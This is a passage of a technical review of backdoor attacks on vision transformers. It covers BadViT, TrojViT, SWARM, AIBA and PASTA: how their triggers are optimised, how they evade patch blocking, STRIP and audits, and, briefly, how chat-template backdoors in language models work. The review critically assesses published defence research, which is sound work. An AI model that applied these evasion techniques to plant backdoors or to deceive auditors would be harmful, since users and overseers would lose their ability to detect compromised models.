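The optimised trigger also needs far less poisoned data than a white square. With the trigger on 0.2% of the training images (about 2,600), the ASR on DeiT-Tiny was still 95.25%. The white square worked at 2% but failed at 1%, with an ASR of 0.02%. The optimised trigger's size matters little, since a 4 by 4 pixel version reached an ASR of 99.87%.

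These figures come from a single pass over the training data, but under this threat model the attacker doesn't decide when the victim stops training. After ten passes, the ASR was still close to 100%, while clean accuracy had fallen by 4.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the size of the model. Yuan and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting to the target class. A victim who trains for longer would therefore be more likely to notice that something is wrong. Only an attacker who runs the training can be sure of stopping early.

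The trigger carries over to other datasets. The patch optimised on ImageNet reached an ASR of 100% on three smaller tasks, after DeiT-Tiny was given a new final classifier and the data for each task was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, adding the trigger to a tenth of the target class's own images, which kept their correct labels, gave an ASR of 95.71%. These experiments don't show that a backdoor survives the move to a new task, because the attacker poisoned each new dataset as well.

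The standard BadViT trigger looks like a small mosaic tile, which a person could easily spot. The researchers made fainter versions by limiting how far the optimisation could change the pixels and by blending the trigger into the image instead of pasting it on top. The ASR was 98.05% under the tightest limit on any single pixel and 100% under the loosest.

Among the fainter triggers, a model that had learned the faintest also responded to two stronger versions made the same way, with ASRs of 96.36% and 99.70%. But a model that had learned the strongest of these three responded to the faintest only 0.14% of the time.

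Yuan and colleagues tested the patch-dropping half of the patch processing defence. In the setting that caught the most triggered images, it flagged 99.6% of them but also 99.6% of the clean ones. They label the second figure a true negative rate in their table, which would make the detector almost perfect, but treat it in the text as the share of clean images wrongly flagged. A threshold calibrated on clean images shouldn't produce so many false alarms, so the test is weak evidence either way.

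They also tried Neural Cleanse, a tool that runs the smallest-change search on one class after another. It correctly detected the backdoor but identified the wrong target class, even though the search covered only 40 of the 1,000 classes. The search found a much smaller change for the wrong class than for the right one.

### TrojViT: few weights, changed in memory

BadViT uses one patch in a position the attacker fixes in advance. TrojViT (Zheng et al., first described in 2022, final version published in 2023) chooses its patches based on the image and the model, then makes very small changes to the weights.

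To choose the patches, the attack measures how strongly a change in each pixel would affect the loss for the target class. It sums the absolute values of these effects over each patch and keeps the patches with the highest totals. The trigger covers one to nine patches in the main experiments, generally more for larger models.

The next step sets the trigger's pixels to draw attention in every layer, as in BadViT, and to raise the probability of the target class directly. When these aims conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the attention signal so that the target class takes priority.

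In a test on DeiT-Small with ImageNet, a trigger optimized only for the target class gave an ASR of 96.84% and a clean accuracy of 77.49%. Adding the attention aim raised these to 99.98% and 79.23%, compared with the untouched model's clean accuracy of 79.47%. A plausible reason for the gain in clean accuracy is that a trigger that already dominates attention requires less disruptive changes to the weights.

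TrojViT's trigger is designed from the start to push images toward the target class, so it has some effect even without a backdoor. It sent 31.23% of images to the target class on the clean DeiT-Small and 6.67% on the clean ViT-Base. BadViT's trigger had almost no such effect. Part of TrojViT's success on small models therefore comes from the trigger acting as an adversarial example, an input that fools a clean model, and restoring the original weights would not remove that part.

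TrojViT starts with a small set of important weights near the output and adjusts them on 384 randomly chosen test images. Half of the objective is to keep clean images classified correctly. As it adjusts the weights, it repeatedly drops those that barely move, which Zheng and colleagues call parameter distillation. On DeiT-Small, this reduced the number of altered weights from 384 to 213, out of 22 million, with an ASR of 99.96% and a clean accuracy of 79.19%. A more aggressive version altered 84 weights, or 345 bits, and still reached an ASR of 99.64%. When the group ran DBIA on the same model, it altered about 440,000 weights.

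The small number of changes matters because TrojViT's main attacker is the memory corrupter described earlier, who must flip every altered bit while someone else's model is running. This attacker must know the model's weights and where they sit in memory, but plays no part in training. A user who inspects the downloaded checkpoint finds no backdoor, and reloading the model from that file removes the backdoor until the attacker flips the bits again.

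Zheng and colleagues also mention a second attacker, a developer who trains a poisoned ViT and uploads it to a model collection. This attacker wouldn't need most of the design, since someone who writes the whole file doesn't have to limit how many bits change. The experiments address the first attacker and count the bits that would have to flip. They don't include hammering a real memory chip, so the later objection that attackers can't freely choose which bits to flip still applies.

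The countermeasure in the same paper also applies only to memory attacks. It stores the last layer's weight matrix as several smaller matrices whose product is the original, so the attacker must alter more numbers to get the same effect. On DeiT-Small, the ASR fell from 99.96% to 75.31%, and the number of altered weights rose from 213 to 320. An attacker who controls training could build the backdoor into the smaller matrices.

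### The mark in the attention maps

A trigger that captures attention changes the attention maps, which a defender can inspect. To measure this change, Liu and colleagues ran all three attacks on ViT-Base and calculated the distance between each image's attention maps with and without the trigger. A larger distance means the trigger's effect is more obvious. The table gives their results on ImageNet, with a plain BadNets-style patch for comparison. The clean model's accuracy was 77.34%.

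| Attack | Change in attention map | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after patch blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.69 | 70.23% | 99.93% | 3.01% |
| TrojViT | 6.21 | 79.01% | 99.68% | 99.41% |
| BadViT | 8.89 | 77.99% | 99.85% | 98.42% |
| DBIA | 12.02 | 74.33% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The three attention-seeking triggers changed the attention map two to four times as much as the plain patch. In pictures of the maps, the bright area moves to the trigger. The ranking varies between datasets, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, BadViT changed the map barely more than BadNets did.

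In the last column, patch blocking stopped the trigger with the weakest mark and almost none of the others, which looks like a contradiction. It failed on TrojViT because that trigger usually covers several patches, and on DBIA because that trigger is larger than the 30 by 30 square in the original version of the defence. Neither reason applies to BadViT, whose trigger is a single patch, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why the defence failed there. One possible reason is that a patch that dominates the plain attention map may not have the highest value in the defence's map, which also takes the class score into account.

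A defender can still use the mark even though patch blocking fails. Huang and colleagues found it by comparing attention heads, which normally attend to different parts of an image. They scored how far the heads in a layer agree, with 1 meaning that all of them spread their attention in the same way. In a model with BadViT, average agreement peaked at 0.840 on clean images and reached 1.000 on triggered ones. For TrojViT, the two values were 0.932 and 0.982. This smaller gap makes TrojViT's triggered images harder to separate from clean ones, and the detector they built on this comparison caught fewer of them.

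The idea of training a model to hide the trigger dates back to the first of these attacks. In 2021, Lv and colleagues proposed a loss term that would make Grad-CAM highlight an area other than the trigger, but they didn't report testing it.

### A backdoor outside the encoder

A ViT classifier has an encoder, which turns the image into a vector called an embedding, and a classification head, the small final layer that turns the embedding into class scores. Some detectors use only embeddings, so whether they can catch TrojViT depends on which weights the attack alters.

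Zheng and colleagues are inconsistent about which weights TrojViT modifies. They describe selecting weights "in the last attention and classification layers", which include part of the encoder, but when discussing defences they write that the attack can start from the weights of the classification head. Huang and colleagues place the backdoor in the head and leave the encoder unchanged, so their results apply to that version.

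If only the head changes, the encoder computes the same embedding for any image as it did before the attack, so comparing it with a clean copy would reveal nothing. The altered head gives certain features that the trigger produces more weight toward the target class. Huang and colleagues tested two embedding-based detectors, which found only 50.2% and 5.0% of the triggered images, and they conclude that triggered embeddings are indistinguishable from clean ones.

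That conclusion is slightly too strong. The first detector flagged 25.8% of clean images, so it did better than guessing. The trigger changes how the encoder's attention heads behave and can fool some clean models on its own, so it must leave some trace in the embedding. The altered weights, however, don't affect the embedding.

People who download a ViT for a new task usually replace the classification head, which removes any backdoor that exists only there. To survive that step, the backdoor has to be in the encoder, where a detector that examines embeddings is more likely to find it.

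## SWARM: a backdoor switched on by an added prompt token

SWARM, a 2024 attack by Yang and colleagues, lets the cloud provider described earlier switch on a backdoor by adding one prompt token to the input, without changing the model's weights. The attack builds on visual prompt tuning, an efficient way to adapt a large model to a new task.

### Adapting a model by adding tokens

Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, so a company with twenty tasks has to store twenty copies of the model. In *Visual Prompt Tuning*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) kept the encoder fixed and learned only a new classification head and a few prompt tokens for each task.

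With $x_0$ for the CLS token, $E_0$ for the patch tokens and $P$ for the prompt tokens, the first layer $L_1$ computes

$$[x_1, Z_1, E_1] = L_1([x_0, P, E_0]),$$

where $Z_1$ is the layer's output for the prompt tokens. Later layers process all the tokens as usual. The prompt tokens are the same for every image and don't stand for any part of it, but they affect the answer because the other tokens attend to them. With 50 prompt tokens, each row of the attention table has 247 entries instead of 197, and the CLS token can draw on any of them.

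This shallow version, which SWARM uses, adds prompt tokens only at the first layer, while a deep version supplies new ones at every layer. On ViT-Base, 50 shallow tokens add 38,400 parameters, about 0.04% of the model's size. Jia and colleagues found that the deep version outperformed full fine-tuning on 20 of 24 recognition tasks and the shallow version did so on nine.

### One model with two modes

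The customer sends the provider a small training set, and sometimes the pretrained model too, then submits images and receives labels. The provider can't choose those images, so the trigger has to be in an image that someone submits.

The trigger is a faint noise pattern over the whole picture that changes each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, so patch blocking has no single region to cover. The extra token, which Yang and colleagues call the switch token, determines whether the model responds to the pattern.

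| Switch token | Clean image | Triggered image |
|---|---|---|
| Absent (clean mode) | Correct label | Correct label |
| Present (backdoored mode) | Correct label | Attacker's label |

Training uses three loss terms to produce this behaviour.

The clean loss, computed without the switch token, trains the ordinary prompt tokens to classify both clean and triggered images correctly.

The backdoor loss applies when the switch token is present. It is low when the model predicts the correct label for clean images and the attacker's label for triggered ones. The ordinary tokens stay fixed during this step, so learning the backdoor can't change the model's behavior in clean mode.

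The third term, cross-mode feature distillation, penalises differences between the features that the model computes for a clean image with and without the switch token. This helps keep accuracy from falling when the provider adds the token, which a customer might notice. On CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), clean accuracy in backdoored mode was 76.36% with this term and 69.75% without it.

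The noise pattern is trained together with the tokens, because it must leave predictions unchanged when only the ordinary tokens are present and trigger the backdoor when the switch token is added. With a random pattern instead, clean accuracy in backdoored mode on CIFAR-100 fell to 28.21%. Training without a switch token, so that one set of tokens had to fit two labels for the same triggered image, gave an ASR of 66.38% and a clean accuracy of only 36.64%.

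### Accuracy in each mode

Yang and colleagues tested SWARM on 17 tasks from VTAB-1k, a benchmark with 1,000 training images per task. The tasks range from recognising flowers to counting objects, and some are hard enough that a model with no backdoor gets most answers wrong. For comparison, they adapted four older attacks to change only the prompt tokens. These were BadNets; WaNet; Blended, which mixes a faint picture into the image; and ISSBA, which makes a different trigger for every image. The table gives averages over the 17 tasks.

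| Attack | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.48% | – | – |
| SWARM, clean mode | 61.50% | 60.82% | – |
| SWARM, backdoored mode | 59.95% | – | 97.90% |
| ISSBA | 55.21% | – | 96.32% |
| BadNets | 52.55% | – | 88.53% |
| Blended | 51.78% | – | 84.76% |
| WaNet | 47.61% | – | 58.74% |

SWARM's ASR was above 95% on every task, but the averages don't show its accuracy losses on some tasks. Yang and colleagues write that triggered images cause no loss of accuracy in clean mode, but on KITTI, a driving dataset, accuracy fell from 69.20% on clean images to 62.59% on triggered ones. In backdoored mode, clean accuracy was more than two points below that of the unattacked model on six of the 17 tasks.

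The loss of clean accuracy may be much larger elsewhere. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a clean accuracy of 57.10% for SWARM on the food-photograph dataset Food101, against 76.56% for a backdoored prompt with no switch. This comparison needs some caution because the SWARM figures match those from 2024 to the second decimal place on three of the six datasets, so the group probably copied them instead of rerunning the attack under its own training conditions.

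### Why the defences found nothing

Yang and colleagues left the switch token out of the detection tests because their attacker would do the same whenever a customer checks the service. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Scale-Up, which brightens an image repeatedly and checks whether the label stays the same, averaged 0.49 over four datasets, and patch processing averaged 0.50. When set to reject 5% of clean images, STRIP missed more than 95% of the triggered ones, about as many as a detector that rejected 5% of all images at random.

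This outcome follows almost directly from the clean loss, which trains the model to treat triggered images like any others in clean mode. The detectors flag images whose labels respond unusually to a disturbance, so they had no active backdoor to find. The patch processing result is even less informative, since that method also scored only 0.49 to 0.59 against the four older attacks, which have no clean mode.

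The paper gives no detection rates for the backdoored mode, the one that would harm the customer. Yang and colleagues argue that checks are too demanding for customers to run often, so a check would rarely coincide with an attack. But Scale-Up needs only the predicted labels, so a customer could apply it to every live image, using about ten extra queries per image. It is unknown how well this would work against SWARM.

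The group also tried to remove the backdoor by retraining the prompt tokens on 1,000 clean images, using three methods. SWARM's ASR stayed above 95% in every case, whereas one of the methods cut the ASR of BadNets on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, to 10.09%. The switch token is absent in clean mode, so retraining in that mode can't change it. The experiment gives the customer more access than the threat model does, because someone who only sends images and receives labels can't retrain anything.

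### An audit of the wrong system

Suppose two providers use the same encoder, classification head and 50 prompt tokens, but one also has a switch token that it leaves out during an audit. Both services then give the same answer to every query, so an auditor can't tell them apart with any number of test images, even if the auditor knows the trigger. Inspecting the model wouldn't help either if the dishonest provider hands over only the ordinary tokens.

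With SWARM, the user tests a system that has no working backdoor, and the attacker later runs a version in which the backdoor works. Someone who downloads a backdoored checkpoint at least tests the file that contains the backdoor.

A provider with this much control doesn't need SWARM. It could swap in a different model or return false labels, so the auditing problem is wider than this attack. But with SWARM, the provider stores only 768 extra numbers instead of a second model. It also doesn't have to work out which images to mislabel, because whoever holds the trigger chooses them.

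Yang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who switches on the backdoor when a self-driving car starts, so that a trigger in the street scene takes effect. Their experiments don't support this scenario, because the triggers were faint noise added directly to the pixels of digital images, and a camera would probably not reproduce such a pattern accurately.

A customer could look for the backdoor by sending the same images again later and checking for changed labels. On Flowers102, clean accuracy was 96.80% in clean mode and 93.53% in backdoored mode, so at least 3.27% of clean images must have changed from a right label to a wrong one. If the provider adds the switch token between two runs of 100 random images, the chance of seeing at least one changed label is at least about 96%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the two accuracies differ by only 0.15 points, so the minimum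 chance is much lower.

A changed label doesn't prove an attack, because honest providers update their services too. *CertClaim* (2026) reports that existing checks on AI coding services either wrongly flag honest providers who make authorised changes or miss models derived from the one the provider claims to run. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a related problem with fairness audits of language models, where the evidence can become outdated without the auditor knowing because the provider controls both the model and the information about it. A provider that adds the switch token only to selected requests could also pass the repeated test.

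Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, address providers that answer an auditor differently from other users. They show that in a fairness audit with 400 queries split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by altering only two answers. In their protocol, the provider must label a much larger set of examples, and cryptography hides which of them the auditor will use. A cheating provider then has to falsify many more answers, so it is easier to catch.

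The protocol offers little protection against SWARM. The provider still knows that the whole set belongs to an audit, so it can leave out the switch token for every input. It doesn't have to falsify any answers, because the model's real answers in clean mode pass the audit.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses secure hardware to link an audit to the deployed service. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the model and code during the audit, then attaches to each later reply signed evidence that the audited model produced it. To stop SWARM, the fingerprint would have to cover the encoder's weights, the prompt tokens and the code that assembles the input. Otherwise the provider could add a token without changing the fingerprint.

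Their prototype ran a language model with eight billion weights on ordinary processors. It cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics card and was about 100 times slower, though the group expects an overhead of about five times with suitable graphics cards. A ViT-Base has about a hundredth as many weights, so the delay per image should be easier to accept. The customer must still trust the hardware maker, and the evidence shows only that the model hasn't changed since the audit, so any backdoor the audit missed is still there.

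### When the user hosts the model

If the customer instead runs the model on its own computers, with a fixed encoder, a fixed head and the same 50 prompt tokens for every image, the provider cannot add the switch token to turn on the backdoor. If the provider hid the switch token among the delivered prompt tokens, the backdoor would always be on, including during the customer's tests.

An attacker could then put the backdoor in the prompt itself. In *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this with prompts made of pixels that frame the image. The ASR was above 99% in most tests. Because this backdoor has no clean mode, it was much easier to detect, and STRIP missed at most 1.35% of triggered images. The attacker could still respond by weakening the trigger. On one model, a weaker trigger had an ASR of 61.56%, and STRIP missed 87.20% of the images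 containing it. These experiments didn't cover prompt tokens inside a ViT.

The attacker could instead put the backdoor in the encoder and let the user activate it unknowingly. In *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker supplies a pretrained model, and the user learns a prompt for a new task without the attacker's involvement. The backdoor works only when the trigger is combined with such a prompt. On the original 1,000-class task, the trigger alone produced the target label 0.10% of the time, the same as in a clean model. After prompt learning on CIFAR-10, one model had an ASR of 98.66%.

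A user who tests the supplied model before adapting it would therefore make the same mistake as SWARM's customer, although here the user's own prompt changes the system. Testing the adapted model avoids this mistake but may still miss the backdoor, since six established defences largely failed against the attack. *BadBone* used CNNs and pixel prompts, so its figures may not carry over to ViTs.

Other ViTs infer their task from a pair of example images, such as a noisy photograph and a clean version of it. Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024), in *Context is the Key*, built a backdoor for these models that works only when the examples specify one particular task. Tests on any other task miss it, even with the trigger present. A user therefore has to test with the same kind of examples that the model will receive in use.

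Some newer systems, described in the survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025), have no fixed list of prompt tokens and instead use a small network to generate new ones for each image. VIPER, the attack in *Exposing Functional Fusion*, hides a backdoor in such a network and offers the network as a plug-in that improves accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, VIPER raised clean accuracy from 86.16% to 91.44% and reached an ASR of 100%. A user can't lock these tokens in advance, but can lock the network that generates them and test the model with the plug-in attached.

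The code that prepares the input can also contain a backdoor. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, 2026) showed this for language models, which often come with a small program that formats each message before the model processes it. An attacker can edit this program to insert hidden instructions when a trigger phrase appears, without changing the model's weights. Running the model on one's own computer doesn't prevent this if the program comes from the attacker.

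A user who freezes the weights, the tokens and the code that assembles them at least tests the same system that will later run. This removes SWARM's advantage, but the user is still in the same position as anyone who downloads a checkpoint.

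## AIBA and PASTA: training the model to keep its attention normal

Someone who downloads a ViT and freezes every part of it still depends on whoever trained it. In AIBA (2025) and PASTA (2026), the attacker is that trainer, who fine-tunes a public ViT on a mixture of clean and triggered images, uploads the result, and later adds the trigger to any image that should activate the backdoor. Triggers in older ViT attacks drew the model's attention, which was visible in the attention maps. AIBA and PASTA aim to leave those maps almost unchanged so that a defender who inspects them finds nothing odd.

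Control of training matters because a backdoor depends on both the trigger and the model's weights. An attacker who controls training can alternate between optimizing the trigger and the weights until the two together meet every objective in the loss.

### What a poisoner can do about attention

*Megatron* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who only supplies correctly labelled images and doesn't know which architecture the victim will train. The attacker optimises the trigger on a separate ViT so that the last layer's attention on a triggered image resembles its attention on an image of the target class, and so that the area around the trigger contributes more to the prediction. The ASR reached up to 96% across four datasets. It stayed above 90% when the trigger was slightly off its trained position.

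Both aims change only the trigger's pixels. The attacker depends on the victim's model responding much as the separate one did, and can't force the victim's attention to stay on its usual patches while the trigger changes the answer. Trying to make the trigger area more important even works against keeping attention normal. Gong and colleagues still report that their attack resisted patch blocking and patch processing.

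### AIBA: a faint trigger where attention is already high

In BadViT, the attacker fixes the trigger's position and designs the trigger to draw attention there. In AIBA, by Wang and colleagues, the attacker instead places the trigger mostly where the model already finds its evidence. For each image, the attacker computes which patches influence the CLS token most, using attention rollout, which combines the attention tables of all layers into one map. The attacker then adds the same faint pattern to the 24 highest-scoring patches out of 196, changing no pixel value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The trigger therefore covers about 12% of the image, and its position differs from image to image.

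AIBA has no loss term for attention. Wang and colleagues found that optimising a trigger to attract attention may distort the attention maps, so they optimise it only to produce the target label and rely on its position to give it influence over the CLS token. A patch that already receives a large share of attention can influence that token without receiving more.

A trigger this faint is hard to learn because the triggered image barely differs from the clean original. Training the model to put two nearly identical images in different classes can also reduce its accuracy on clean images. The attacker therefore updates the trigger and the model in turn on every small batch of images, and one pass through the training data was enough.

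The table shows results for DeiT-Base on ImageNet, where the clean model's accuracy was 81.80%. The last column is the sum of the differences between the attention maps with and without the trigger, averaged over images. These values are on a different scale from the attention distances given earlier for BadViT, TrojViT and DBIA.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR | Change in attention map |
|---|---|---|---|
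| BadNets | 80.42% | 96.03% | 0.091 |
| WaNet | 80.33% | 93.84% | 0.011 |
| DBIA | 80.65% | 97.38% | 0.503 |
| TrojViT | 81.22% | 98.98% | 0.399 |
| BadViT | 81.04% | 99.76% | 0.417 |
| AIBA | 81.54% | 99.97% | 0.078 |

AIBA changed the attention maps at most about a fifth as much as the attention-seeking triggers did, and it reduced accuracy the least. Its advantage over the two general attacks, BadNets and WaNet, is less clear. BadNets changed the maps only slightly more than AIBA, and WaNet, which faintly warps the whole picture, changed them far less. Wang and colleagues explain that neither attack interferes with attention during training. AIBA did best on their two other measures, which compare the maps as images, and their example maps show visible anomalies from BadNets and WaNet.

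Four triggered patches gave an ASR of 99.76%, with a smaller change in the attention map (0.047). The other 20 patches add almost nothing to the attack on an undefended model, but they help a great deal when a defender covers patches.

### AIBA against the ViT defences

The original patch blocking covers one region. Wang and colleagues strengthened it to cover the patches with the highest attention, up to 16.

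| Patches covered | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.54% | 99.97% |
| 1 | 81.50% | 99.93% |
| 4 | 81.35% | 99.80% |
| 8 | 81.02% | 99.26% |
| 16 | 77.53% | 85.18% |

Covering 16 patches leaves at least eight copies of the trigger, so the test doesn't cover enough patches to remove them all. The last row suggests that the ASR would keep falling if the defender covered 24 or more. But the trigger is in the same patches that show the object, so the defender can't remove it without also removing evidence for the correct class. Going from 8 to 16 patches already lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

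Patch processing flagged 1.7% to 3.8% of the triggered images, depending on how much of the image it dropped, and wrongly flagged 9% to 11% of the clean ones. It flagged triggered images less often because their labels were unusually stable. With 24 copies of the trigger in an image, random dropping rarely removes enough of them to change the label.

The shuffling half of the defence should detect unusual stability, but it couldn't flag anything in this test. It flags an image whose label changes fewer times than a threshold, and calibration on clean images set that threshold to zero, which happens when at least a tenth of them keep their label through every shuffle. Wang and colleagues concluded that shuffling didn't work as expected and analysed only the dropping results. A defender might do better against AIBA than these figures suggest by calibrating shuffling differently, for instance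 with smaller squares that scramble clean images more.

AIBA suits an attacker who can edit a digital file before it reaches the model, because the attacker has to compute an attention map for each image and then change pixel values by tiny amounts in the right patches. The attacker can't make these changes by putting a sticker in front of a camera.

### A trigger that works from patches it never occupied in training

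Liu and colleagues began PASTA with an experiment on position. They trained backdoors with the trigger in one place, then moved it to every other place at test time and averaged the results:

$$\mathrm{TRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{ASR}_i ,$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}_i$ is the attack success rate with the trigger in position $i$ and $n$ is the number of positions. TRE stands for "trigger radiating effect", their name for the way a ViT backdoor spreads to patches that never held the trigger.

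In a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate averaged over 900 trigger positions was about 10% in all four tests, roughly chance for a ten-class model. Moving the trigger by a few pixels was enough to make the attack fail. A ViT on ImageNet has 196 positions, one per patch. After training with the trigger in the centre, the average was 79.76% for a faint pattern added to the picture and 99.30% for a stronger pattern that replaced the patch. The two experiments used different datasets, but that doesn't explain the gap, because a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet also scored only 5.04% and 7.52% with two sizes of trigger.

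This may be because a ViT passes every patch through the same matrices, so the same pattern produces nearly the same token anywhere in the picture, apart from the position vector that the model adds. Position still matters somewhat, since a faint trigger trained in the top-left corner worked well only in that corner's row and column. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the position vectors a ViT learns are most alike within a row or column, which would explain this result.

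The average ASR rose from 67.01% to 98.89% as Liu and colleagues made the faint trigger pattern eight times stronger. Training with the trigger in one of two positions, chosen separately for each image, raised the average by about 10 points when both positions were away from the edges. Two opposite corners gave 68.82%, less than a single central position.

Not every ViT backdoor spreads in this way. On ImageNet, the attack success rate averaged over all patches was 1.17% for a BadNets-style patch and 2.33% for DBIA, but 99.83% for BadViT. An attacker using BadViT can therefore already paste the trigger almost anywhere, but that trigger is a conspicuous mosaic tile. PASTA achieves the same flexibility with a trigger that people can't see.

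### What PASTA's objective rewards

For each poisoned training image, the attacker places the trigger at a position chosen at random from several spread across the image. The loss has four terms.

| Term | What it rewards | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct labels on clean images | The model passes the user's tests |
| Attack | The target label on triggered images, wherever the trigger sits | A backdoor that works from any patch |
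| Normal attention | An attention map that matches that of the same image without the trigger | Little for an inspection of the maps to find |
| Invisibility | Small changes to the pixels | A person sees an ordinary picture |

The accuracy term depends only on the model's weights, and the invisibility term only on the trigger. The attack and attention terms depend on both. If the attacker perfected the trigger first, later training would change the attention that the trigger was made to match. Liu and colleagues instead alternate between improving the trigger for a few passes and the model for a few more, so that each stays suited to the other.

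The attention formula allows a trigger to decide the answer while attention stays the same. PASTA's attention term keeps the weights $A$ in the product $AV$ close to normal but does not directly limit the values $V$. The CLS token could therefore give the triggered patch its usual small weight and still receive different information from it. Liu and colleagues write that it remains unclear how the model picks up the trigger, so this explanation is untested.

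The two hiding terms compete with the attack. On a very small ViT trained on the ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR was 99.72% when the hiding terms had little weight. With the heaviest weights it fell to 10.80%, about chance level, because training had made the trigger too weak for the backdoor to work.

The main experiments used ViT-Base.

| Dataset | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, PASTA | Average ASR over all patches |
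|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten-class subset | 96.80% | 96.00% | 98.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.07% | 97.59% | 99.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.65% | 90.95% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 77.34% | 73.38% | 97.70% |

Liu and colleagues write that PASTA lowers clean accuracy by at most 2.96 points, but their own figures show a drop of 3.96 points on ImageNet, the hardest task. BadViT and TrojViT don't lower accuracy there, so a user who compares a downloaded model with the published accuracy of its architecture has more reason to suspect a model backdoored with PASTA, even though PASTA keeps the model's attention closer to normal.

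The attack also reached an average ASR over all patches of at least 99.40% on each of four other ViT architectures, although one of them, BEiT, lost 5.9 points of accuracy. Training the smallest ViT on one consumer graphics card took under an hour for CIFAR-10 and about 23 hours for ImageNet, so an attacker doesn't need a large budget to control training.

The attention term had a clear effect on ImageNet, where the distance between PASTA's attention maps with and without the trigger was 0.37, against 2.69 to 12.02 for the four older attacks compared earlier. On CIFAR-10, however, the distance was 1.10 for PASTA and 0.62 for BadNets. Across four measures and four datasets, PASTA came first in 11 of 16 comparisons.

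### One trigger patch and many

Liu and colleagues tested the backdoor against the two operations used in patch processing, dropping patches and shuffling them. The table gives the ASR on the ten-class subset of ImageNet after each operation.

| Triggers in each image | Drop | Shuffle | Shuffle, then drop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, same patch every time | 38.2% | 43.0% | 34.0% | 38.4% |
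| 10, same patches every time | 92.6% | 92.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |
| 20, random patches | 96.0% | 96.6% | 93.0% | 95.2% |

With a single trigger, PASTA did badly, and worse on average than the older attacks with visible patches. The drop under shuffling is surprising, because shuffling removes nothing and the backdoor is supposed to work from any patch. This may be because the shuffled squares needn't line up with the model's patches, so a trigger can land across several of them. The faint pattern may also depend on the image around it being intact.

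These operations cut clean accuracy from 96% to between about 52% and 81%, so they are impractical as a remedy for every image, but Doan and colleagues built a detector that uses the label changes they cause. On CIFAR-10, it caught 73.4% of PASTA images with one trigger in a fixed patch and 4.0% of those with ten triggers. The 4.0% is hard to interpret alone, because the detector caught only 0.54% of BadViT images in the same experiments but 90.61% in a retest by Huang and colleagues, who used a different model and dataset. However, both PASTA figures come from the same set-up, so the fall from 73.4% to 4.0% is good evidence that extra copies of the trigger make detection harder.

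Patch blocking gave a similar result.

| Dataset | Accuracy, undefended → blocked | ASR after blocking, 1 trigger | ASR after blocking, 10 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten-class subset | 96.00% → 87.40% | 57.40% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.59% → 73.93% | 61.48% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.95% → 73.92% | 55.59% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 73.38% → 62.20% | 96.52% | 100.00% |

Blocking lowered accuracy by 8.6 to 23.7 points, 15 on average, and did nothing against ten triggers. In the original experiments by Subramanya and colleagues, a ViT-Base's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. The difference can't come from the dataset alone, because blocking lowered the accuracy of a model with DBIA on CIFAR-10 by just 0.2 points. Models trained with PASTA seem unusually sensitive to a black square, though Liu and colleagues don't investigate why.

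They attribute the results with ten triggers to blocking covering only one location and to PASTA's triggers not standing out in the attention maps. The single-trigger results support the first reason much better than the second. If the trigger were fully hidden in the maps, the blocking square would cover it only by luck, and the ASR should have stayed close to 99%. It fell to around 60% on three of the four datasets. BadViT's trigger is far more conspicuous, yet its ASR stayed above 98% under the same defence on three of the four. So the attention term alone doesn't defeat patch blocking. It constrains only the attention weights, but the defence's map also reflects the class score, so a trigger that decides the class may still score highly there.

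Liu and colleagues also tried four defences first built for CNNs. Neural Cleanse, the smallest-change search, flags a model when its suspicion score is above 2. BadNets scored 7.05 and BadViT 6.13. PASTA scored below 2, as did DBIA, TrojViT and WaNet, so passing this test isn't unusual for a ViT backdoor. STRIP's uncertainty scores for triggered and clean images largely overlapped. The other two defences, both pruning methods, harmed the model at least as much as they weakened the backdoor. One of them removed a tenth of the neurons from a small ViT, which lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 27.6% but reduced the ASR by only 10.6 points.

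### Why many copies defeat a defence that removes few

Suppose that a defence drops each square of the image with probability $r$, independently of the others, and that the attacker has put copies of the trigger in $k$ different squares. The defence removes every copy with probability $r^k$, so the chance that at least one survives is

$$1 - r^k .$$

Doan and colleagues got their best results by dropping about a tenth of the squares. If each square is dropped independently with probability $r$ and the trigger has $k$ copies, each in its own square, the chance that at least one of 20 tests removes every copy is $1-(1-r^k)^{20}$.

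| Copies of the trigger | At least one survives, $r=0.1$ | All vanish in at least one of 20 trials, $r=0.1$ | At least one survives, $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 18% | 75% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 2% | 87.5% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | practically 0% | 99.9% |

Repeating the dropping test helps the defender against a single trigger, but a second copy of the trigger undoes most of that gain, and a third makes the test nearly useless. The defender could drop more of the image, but clean images then begin to change label too, and with ten copies at least one survives 99.9% of the time even when half the image is dropped. Shen and colleagues make the same point about their own attack, noting that dropping mainly works by removing trigger evidence at random.

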